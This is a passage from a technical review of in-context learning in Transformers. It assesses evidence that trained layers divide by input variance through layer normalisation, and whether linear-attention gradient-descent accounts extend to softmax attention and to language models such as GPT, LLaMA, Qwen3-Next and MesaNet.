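The constant R has to be large because the standard deviation in each normalisation should depend only on the divisor, but the small entries also change it slightly. In the example, the network predicts 10.23 with R = 10 and 10.48 with R = 100. Accuracy therefore requires extreme weights, as Hagiwara acknowledges. For N = 50 and R = 100, the embedding contains weights of 1/5,000 and the second layer weights of 500,000.

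An earlier version, published in July as *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), had no mask. Without the mask, the query enters the sums as an extra data point with label zero. In the example above, the point (4, 0) cancels the upward trend, so the slope is 0 and the prediction is 3. The July paper assumes that N is large enough to make the extra point's effect negligible, but with 50 standard Gaussian inputs, a query at x = 2 raises the measured variance by about 8%.

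Both versions handle only one input variable and an intercept. With more variables, V becomes a matrix, but layer normalisation can only divide a token by a single number. Akyürek and colleagues' method, which uses one division per example, would still work but would need more than two layers.

### Ten training runs

To see whether training finds such a solution, Hagiwara trained networks of this size on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had 50 examples with standard Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance 0.04. The intercept and slope were also standard Gaussian. The training target was the least-squares prediction, not the label at the query.

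The trained read-out could combine all four entries of all 51 tokens. An ℓ1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the weights' absolute values to the loss, discouraged it from using more entries than necessary. Hagiwara hoped this would make the solution easier to interpret.

If a network divides by V in its second layer, the normalisation there should multiply the query's entries by a factor proportional to 1/V. Hagiwara therefore measured, over 1,000 new prompts, the correlation between 1/V and the reciprocal of the standard deviation at the query token. The table lists the ten runs in order of their mean squared distance from the least-squares prediction.

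| Test error | Correlation with 1/V |
|---|---|
| 0.000058 | 0.97 |
| 0.000090 | 0.46 |
| 0.000095 | 0.35 |
| 0.000096 | 0.82 |
| 0.000101 | 0.66 |
| 0.000109 | 0.99 |
| 0.000114 | 0.80 |
| 0.000269 | 0.42 |
| 0.000307 | 0.54 |
| 0.003176 | 0.22 |

Hagiwara analysed only the first of these. Regressing its output on ten candidate terms gave coefficients of 1.0003 for ȳ, 1.0004 for (C/V)x_q and −1.0027 for (C/V)x̄, almost exactly the formula's 1, 1 and −1. The other coefficients were all below 0.02 in magnitude.

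The median error was about nine times higher in the unmasked July experiment. The mask probably accounts for much of the improvement, although the July penalty also covered the input weights. Again, only two of ten runs had a correlation above 0.9. The run that Hagiwara analysed had an error of 0.00072 and a correlation of 0.91, but the most accurate run, with an error of 0.00063, had a correlation of only 0.51. The July paper concludes that networks of this size may reach the least-squares solution in several ways.

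### Weaknesses in the evidence

The regression coefficients mostly restate the test error, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. Any network trained to imitate least squares accurately will produce output that fits the least-squares formula. The target has a variance of about 2, so an error of 0.000058 implies that the formula explains about 99.997% of the variance, which is what the regression found.

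The correlation concerns the mechanism, but a threshold of 0.9 is too low to identify division by V. With 50 Gaussian inputs, V usually lies between about 0.6 and 1.4, and over that range 1/V is close to a straight line. The exact correlation between V and 1/V on such prompts is −√(45/49), or about −0.96. A normalisation whose multiplier fell linearly as V rose would therefore also pass the test.

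A low correlation does not rule out division either. Multiplying all the entries of a token by the same positive number does not change the normalised result. A network could therefore produce g·(V, e, −e, −V), with a factor g that changes from prompt to prompt, and still divide e by V exactly. Its standard deviation would then follow gV instead of V. Some of the runs with weak correlations may work this way, while others may use a different method.

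Even the analysed network probably does not match the construction closely. With R = 100, the construction's read-out weight would be 5,000, which would add 0.05 to the training loss at Hagiwara's penalty of 0.00001. That is hundreds of times the trained network's error, so the penalty would have strongly discouraged such weights during training.

The read-out also differs from the construction, where it uses only the query token. In the trained network, the query token supplied nearly all of the (C/V)x_q term, but the context tokens supplied 95% of the ȳ term and 76% of the (C/V)x̄ term. Hagiwara argues that this still fits the construction, because adding up the context tokens with nearly equal weights produces multiples of ȳ and (C/V)x̄. But in the construction those tokens contain least-squares residuals, which add up to zero. The trained layers must therefore process the means differently,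 and the fact that attention weights are not unique does not by itself show that the rest of the mechanism is the same.

### Comparison with gradient steps

Hagiwara also compared the analysed network with gradient descent on the slope, starting from zero and with the means already subtracted. At the best learning rate, gradient descent had an error of 0.043 after one step and 0.000061 after four. The trained network's error was 0.000058, so one step is not enough to explain it, but four steps are about as accurate.

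The reported errors imply that, at this learning rate, each step multiplies the remaining error in the slope by 1 − V. After four steps, the remaining fraction is (1 − V)⁴, which is tiny when V is close to 1 and grows quickly as V moves away from 1. The squared error averaged over all possible prompts of this kind should be about 0.0004, several times the value measured on 1,000 of them. About half of that average comes from the roughly one context in a thousand whose variance V exceeds 1.7, so the near tie between the network and four gradient steps might not hold on another sample.

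Hagiwara argues that a two-layer network of this size is too simple to take four steps. The July paper needs three layers to construct just two. However, this comparison considers only plain gradient descent. Trained linear stacks learn GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps. For centred data, two GD++ layers can leave a fraction

(1 − V)(1 − (9/4)V(1 − V/3)²)

of the slope error. The first factor comes from a step of size 1, and the second from a step of size 9/4 after an input transformation with γ = 1/3. The expected squared error is about 0.0005, close to that of four plain steps, and tuning the three coefficients would lower it. Fitting the intercept as well would make the task harder, so this does not prove that the trained networks use GD++. It does mean that an error of around 0.0001 from two layers is weak evidence of division.

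Testing on rescaled inputs would distinguish between the two explanations much better. If the inputs double, V is about 4. A network that divides by V should still be accurate, as long as its small entries stay small enough. Four gradient steps with the old learning rate would multiply the slope error by (1 − 4)⁴ = 81. Hagiwara tested only on prompts from the training distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists as an open problem whether one can certify which in-context algorithm a model runs by examining its internal mechanism, and this remains unresolved for this small network.

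The choice of training target also matters, and Hagiwara leaves training on ordinary labels to future work. Using them would hardly change the ideal predictor, because with 50 examples and so little noise the best ridge penalty is almost negligible. But the label noise has a variance of 0.04, hundreds of times the errors in question, so 5,000 ordinary labels might not be enough for a network to learn such a precise formula.

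### The case for learned gradient descent

Hagiwara motivates the work by saying that experiments have not yet settled whether training produces gradient descent. This is reasonable for deep Transformers with softmax attention and MLPs, where most of the evidence comes from comparing predictions. But it is too sceptical about a single linear self-attention layer without normalisation, since von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained weights match the gradient descent construction.

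The evidence for learned division is weaker by the same standard. It consists of predictions, a correlation and a regression on the outputs of one run, with no match between trained and constructed weights.

The two results are compatible, since a layer without normalisation cannot divide. The position of the normalisation also matters. Von Oswald and colleagues placed it before a linear attention layer, as is usual in Transformers, and the trained layer then did worse than one gradient step and resembled it less closely. They suggest that normalising loses information about the inputs and labels. For instance, the tokens (x, y) and (2x, 2y) become identical. In that position, normalisation divides each example by its own standard deviation before attention sums over the examples. Hagiwara's networks normalise after attention, when a token can already contain a sum over the whole context,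 such as V.

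## How far the reductions carry to softmax attention and language models (2022 to 2026)

In December 2022, von Oswald and colleagues conjectured that language models also learn in context by gradient descent. The same month, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argued that pretrained GPT models do, and supported the claim by comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning. Critics soon found faults in the comparison. Since then, several groups have looked for exact links between softmax and linear attention.

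### Attention as a trained linear layer

The argument of Dai and colleagues starts from an old fact about linear layers, which Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. Suppose that gradient descent trains a layer with starting weights W_0. Each training input x_t produces an error signal e_t, which is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by the learning rate. The update adds the outer product e_t x_tᵀ to the weights. After training, the layer's output for a new input x is therefore

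Wx = W_0 x + Σ e_t (x_tᵀx).

The sum is linear attention over the training history, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. For an input x orthogonal to all the training inputs, the layer outputs W_0 x, the same output as before training.

Dai and colleagues use this dual form in reverse. They drop the softmax from an attention head and separate the demonstrations (the labelled examples in the prompt) from the rest of the text. The head's output is then (W_0 + ΔW)q, where q is the query vector, W_0 comes from the text of the question, and ΔW = Σ v_i k_iᵀ comes from the demonstrations. They call the values v_i "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

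The reverse direction, reading an attention head as a layer trained by gradient descent, is weaker. The e_t in a trained layer are error signals, but the v_i in an attention head are outputs of the value matrix and need not measure an error on any task. The sum always descends the loss −Σ v_iᵀW k_i, but this loss has no minimum, as with the additive fast-weight rule.

Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, object that Dai and colleagues leave the loss and the training data unspecified and rely on linear attention. They fill both gaps with a function φ for which φ(k)ᵀφ(q) equals the exponential of kᵀq. One softmax layer then gives the same output as a model Wφ(x) after one gradient step on

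−(1/ηD) Σ v_iᵀ W φ(k_i),

where D is the softmax's divisor. This is exact, but the loss still has no minimum, and D changes with the query. The result also holds for any trained or random weights, so it can't show what a model has learned.

### GPT models compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They either gave each model up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and used each example once, in the same order as the prompt.

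| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers corrected by fine-tuning that in-context learning also gets right | 86% | 89% | None |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention scores within the question | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random scores |

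The first row is the most impressive, but it partly reflects how accurate in-context learning is. The smaller model got 75% of all questions right with demonstrations, so a large overlap with any other method is likely. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the overlap was 92% and the model's overall accuracy with demonstrations was 93%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only slightly, from 71% without any examples to 74%.

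As further support, Dai and colleagues added a momentum term to attention, modeled on the one used in gradient descent. This raised a 350-million-parameter model's average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the term is a decaying sum of recent value vectors and, as they point out, gives recent tokens more influence. That may help a language model whether or not its attention performs gradient descent.

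### Untrained models and a faulty measure

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length one before computing the changes, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Let z be the output without examples, and suppose that in-context learning gives z + r and fine-tuning gives z + r′, where r and r′ are unrelated random vectors, each √3 times as long as z. In high dimensions, r and r′ are nearly orthogonal to z and to each other, so both sums are about twice as long as z. After scaling, the two changes point along r − z and r′ − z. Because both contain −z, their cosine similarity is about 1/4, higher than the average Dai and colleagues had measured.

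Without the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Deutch and colleagues also corrected the comparison of attention scores to measure the similarity of the changes. They then applied both measures to a model with random weights, which cannot have learned any algorithm.

| Dataset | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
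|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, which holds for the attention outputs, where both average 0.09, but not for the attention scores, where the trained model averages 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. Most of that difference comes from one dataset. On both measures, the remaining similarity is small, and much of it does not depend on training.

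They also point out that during in-context learning a demonstration can affect a layer only through the layers below it, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for a layer also depends on all the layers above. They therefore tried a version of fine-tuning in which each layer predicts the next token itself and learns only from its own error. Its average similarity to in-context learning was 0.17 for attention outputs and 0.34 for attention scores, compared with 0.10 and 0.27 for ordinary fine-tuning. The modified method also makes much larger updates, which may account for part of the gain.

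### Order, sparsity and the meaning of gradient descent

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, use the order of the examples as evidence that in-context learning in language models differs from gradient descent. Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more across orders than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with stochastic gradient descent or Adam.

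Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it processes one example at a time, as in the experiments of Dai and colleagues. A stack of linear layers with a causal mask can also depend on order, because reordering the examples changes what the second layer receives. Order sensitivity therefore rules out full-batch gradient descent but not every algorithm built from gradient steps.

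Shen and colleagues also compare LLaMA's weights with the one-step construction. With 4,096 entries each for the input and the label, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. However, sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the token space would fill the construction's matrices with non-zero entries without changing what the layer computes. Comparing the ranks of the matrices would be a better test, because rotation preserves rank.

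Their comparison of fine-tuning with in-context learning is stronger evidence. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for 200 passes over the same one to eight examples and compared the ten most probable next tokens. The fine-tuned model agreed less with the prompted model than the prompted model agreed with itself when the examples came in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed many more examples to become accurate:

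| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

A large model will overfit after 200 passes over eight examples, so this fine-tuning is harsher than the single pass that Dai and colleagues used. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, in case the model's implicit linear rule is stored there. But in the one-step construction, the updated rule exists only in the sum over the context examples, so changing the value matrix has no effect on a prompt without examples.

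Much of the dispute comes from two uses of "gradient descent", as Deutch and colleagues observe. In the regression studies, gradient descent updates a small linear model while the Transformer's weights stay fixed. Dai and colleagues mean the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to its own weights, which is far more complicated. The evidence against their claim is good, but we can infer little from it about whether some layers of a language model fit a small model to their context.

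### Context as a change to the next layer's weights

Context can also stand in for a change of weights in a different part of the network. The MLP after an attention layer begins by multiplying the incoming vector by a matrix W. Let f be the incoming vector when the prompt contains only the query, and g the vector when it also contains the context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, add to W the matrix

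ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ/‖f‖².

Since fᵀf = ‖f‖², the new matrix gives (W + ΔW)f = Wf + W(g − f) = Wg. The modified MLP therefore produces the same output without the context as the original does with it. ΔW is an outer product, so it has rank one, and it has the smallest sum of squared entries of any change that satisfies (W + ΔW)f = Wg.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every token position, every layer and the usual placement of layer normalisation. Because the residual connection carries part of the context's effect around the MLP, the MLP's last bias must also change. They check the formula on Transformers trained for regression and leave language models for later work.

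The proof uses no property of the weights, so the identity holds just as well for an untrained network. It also gives a different ΔW for every query. The running example shows how little this change has to do with the rule that the layer fits to the context. With the step size 1/2, the linear layer fits the weights (0.5, 0) and predicts with them for every query. Treat the final read-out as W, and the formula gives these changes to the weights on the two input entries:

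| Query | Prediction | Change to the input weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | (0.25, −0.25) |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Each change is a multiple of the query, so it reproduces one prediction without containing the rule behind it.

As tokens are added to the context, Dherin and colleagues then write the successive weight changes as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any sequence of weight changes can be written this way, because one can always choose a linear loss with the required gradient. For linear attention with suitable weights, they recover a true least-squares gradient step, but this shows only that such weights exist.

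Their experiments also compared the implicit changes with ordinary fine-tuning of the MLP in a Transformer trained on regression. Both reduced the test loss in similar ways, and the two sets of updates stayed closely aligned. An untrained baseline like the one Deutch and colleagues used would show how much of this similarity comes from training. In another test, the implicit changes shrank as the context grew when the network used attention, but not when it used a recurrent layer. Averaging could explain much of the shrinkage, because one more example changes an average of N examples by only about 1/N.

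A single ΔW that works for many queries would be more informative. Dherin and colleagues used least squares to fit one to up to 100 queries for the same context, and its error on new queries fell as they fitted it to more queries. In the running example, any two queries that are not multiples of each other are enough to recover (0.5, 0), the weights from the gradient step.

### Softmax attention with long prompts

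For some data, softmax attention itself becomes linear as the prompt grows. Suppose that the tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance C. The softmax in effect multiplies the Gaussian density by exp(uᵀz), which moves its mean to m + Cu and leaves its shape unchanged. For a query token z_q, u = W_KᵀW_Q z_q, so over an infinitely long prompt the layer's output is

W_V(m + C W_KᵀW_Q z_q).

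If m is zero, this is also the limit of linear attention. The regression task satisfies the condition when the inputs and the noise are Gaussian with mean zero, because the pairs (x_i, y_i) in one prompt are then also Gaussian. When p and b are zero, both kinds of layer approach the prediction c wᵀΛA x_q.

Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, show how fast this happens. The mean squared difference between the output for N tokens and its limit is at most

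c₁σ⁶ ln N / N^(c₂/σ²),

where σ ≥ 1 bounds the spread of the tokens, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the layer's weights. The bound covers many non-Gaussian distributions as well, but then the limit is generally not linear. If every token is 1 or −1 with equal probability, for instance, the softmax average approaches tanh u, which levels off as u grows.

Convergence can be very slow because the exponentials may give most of the weight to a few tokens. For standard Gaussian tokens, the weighted average is about as reliable as a plain average of N e^(−‖u‖²) tokens. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, that is about 3,700 tokens when ‖u‖ = 1, but only about one when ‖u‖ = 3. Softmax attention that focuses on a few tokens is therefore far from the linear limit at ordinary prompt lengths.

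Boursier and Boyer prove a similar bound for the gradients. A softmax layer trained on long enough prompts therefore ends with a loss at most slightly above that of the infinite-prompt model. This extends the convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues for linear layers to softmax regression on long prompts, but only in the limit where Γ becomes Λ, so the result does not determine how a softmax layer should shrink its estimate in a short context. Tokens in real text are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to language models.

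### Pairs of softmax heads

With short prompts, two softmax heads can approximate a linear one. He, Pan and colleagues (*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, 2025) trained single softmax layers with several heads on the regression task, starting from random weights. In every head, the part of the key-query product that compares inputs became a multiple of the identity. The multiples were nearly equal in size, but some were positive and others negative. Each head's value weight had the same sign as its key-query multiple, and the value weights added up to about zero.

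A short expansion shows why this pattern is useful. Take one head with A = εI and value weight c, and another with −εI and −c. For small ε, the first head gives example i the weight

(1/N)[1 + ε(x_i − x̄)ᵀx_q],

where x̄ is the mean of the context inputs, and the second head gives it the same weight with −ε. Adding the two outputs cancels the constant parts and leaves

(2cε/N) Σ y_i (x_i − x̄)ᵀx_q.

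This is a gradient step from zero on inputs with their mean subtracted, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. The terms in ε² also cancel, so the approximation is accurate even for moderate ε.

In the running example, the scores with the query (1, −1) are 1, −1 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the positive head's average label is 0.766 and the negative head's is 0.566. Each average is mostly the mean label, 0.667, but their difference divided by 2ε is 0.998, close to the plain gradient step's prediction of 1. Subtracting the mean input also brings the fitted direction closer to that of the true rule, (2, −1). The plain step gives a multiple of (3, 0), and the centred step gives a multiple of (5/3, −4/3).

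This explains why von Oswald and colleagues needed two softmax heads to match one linear head. A layer with only one softmax head cannot cancel the mean label. It instead learns what He and colleagues describe as kernel smoothing, and it has higher error than a layer with two or more heads.

He and colleagues also found that softmax layers handled prompts longer than those in training better than linear layers did, because the softmax divides by its own total. Linear attention needs an explicit factor such as 1/N, which is built into the layer in most regression studies. When input variances differed, the heads learned a preconditioner. When one prompt contained several regression tasks, separate heads handled separate tasks if there were enough heads. If there were more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, individual heads handled several tasks at once.

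These trained weights have a recognisable formula, so they extend the linear result to softmax attention more convincingly than the identities that hold for all weights do. But the training data were still regression prompts.

### Kernel steps for classification

Small attention scores suit linear regression, but the nonlinearity of the softmax helps on other tasks. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied classification of points on a sphere. For each prompt they drew several hidden class vectors at random and labelled every point with the nearest one. The labels y_i are now vectors with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

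One gradient step from zero on cross-entropy loss gives the linear layer's formula, as it does on logistic loss for two classes. The class scores are (η/n) Σ y_i x_iᵀx_q, where n is the number of examples, plus a term that is the same for every class and so does not affect the final probabilities.

For inputs of length one, a softmax layer can replace x_iᵀx_q with a Gaussian kernel, which falls off with the distance between the two points:

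exp(−‖x_i − x_q‖²/2σ²).

Here σ sets the kernel's width and no longer denotes a noise level. The softmax also divides by the sum of these similarities. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this division as a learning rate that adapts to the context and shrinks when many examples lie near the query.

The kernel can distinguish classes that the linear layer scores equally. Suppose the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) belong to class 1, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) to class 2. The inputs of each class add up to zero, so the linear layer gives both classes a score of zero for every query. For a query at (1, 0), a softmax layer with σ = 1 gives class 1 a total weight of 0.61 and class 2 a total weight of 0.39.

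Dragutinović and colleagues report that trained linear and softmax layers behaved like their constructions, and that the softmax layer was more accurate on difficult versions of the task. Both the kernel and the adaptive learning rate contributed to its advantage. As with the linear layer, these experiments cannot distinguish a single gradient step from kernel smoothing.

The regression and classification results together suggest that a softmax layer's algorithm depends on its training task. *Why In-Context Learning Models are Good Few-Shot Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about Transformers in general. It argues that pretraining gives a model a learning algorithm suited to its training data, and that this algorithm need not match any existing method, including gradient-based ones.

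### Linear attention in recent language models

Some recent language models use forms of linear attention, so a reduction would not have to begin by removing a softmax. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and softmax attention in the fourth. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, released the following month, uses the same ratio, with a variant of the delta rule that allows finer control over forgetting.

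The gated delta rule shrinks the old state by a factor α_t before correcting it towards the new value:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − α_t S_(t−1)k_t) k_tᵀ.

In the running example, with β = 1 and α = 0.9, the state ends at (1.90, −0.62) instead of the true rule, (2, −1), because at every step it loses part of what it has stored. This loss hurts when one rule generates all the examples, but it can help when the rule changes partway through the text.

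Von Oswald and colleagues introduced MesaNet in 2025 and tested it at about a billion parameters. At each token, its layer is built to solve a ridge regression from the keys to the values seen so far, using the conjugate gradient method, and apply the solution to the query vector. With inputs as keys, labels as values, a penalty of 1 and no forgetting, it would predict 1.5 in the running example, as ridge regression does.

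In models like these, the designers choose the update rule, so the algorithm that acts on the keys and values is known. Training determines the keys, values and gates, which are harder to interpret than the inputs and labels of a regression prompt. The regression studies reduced trained layers to short formulas, but those layers were all small and were trained on synthetic data whose structure the researchers knew. Doing the same for a layer of Qwen3-Next or MesaNet would require finding out what its keys and values represent in ordinary text.
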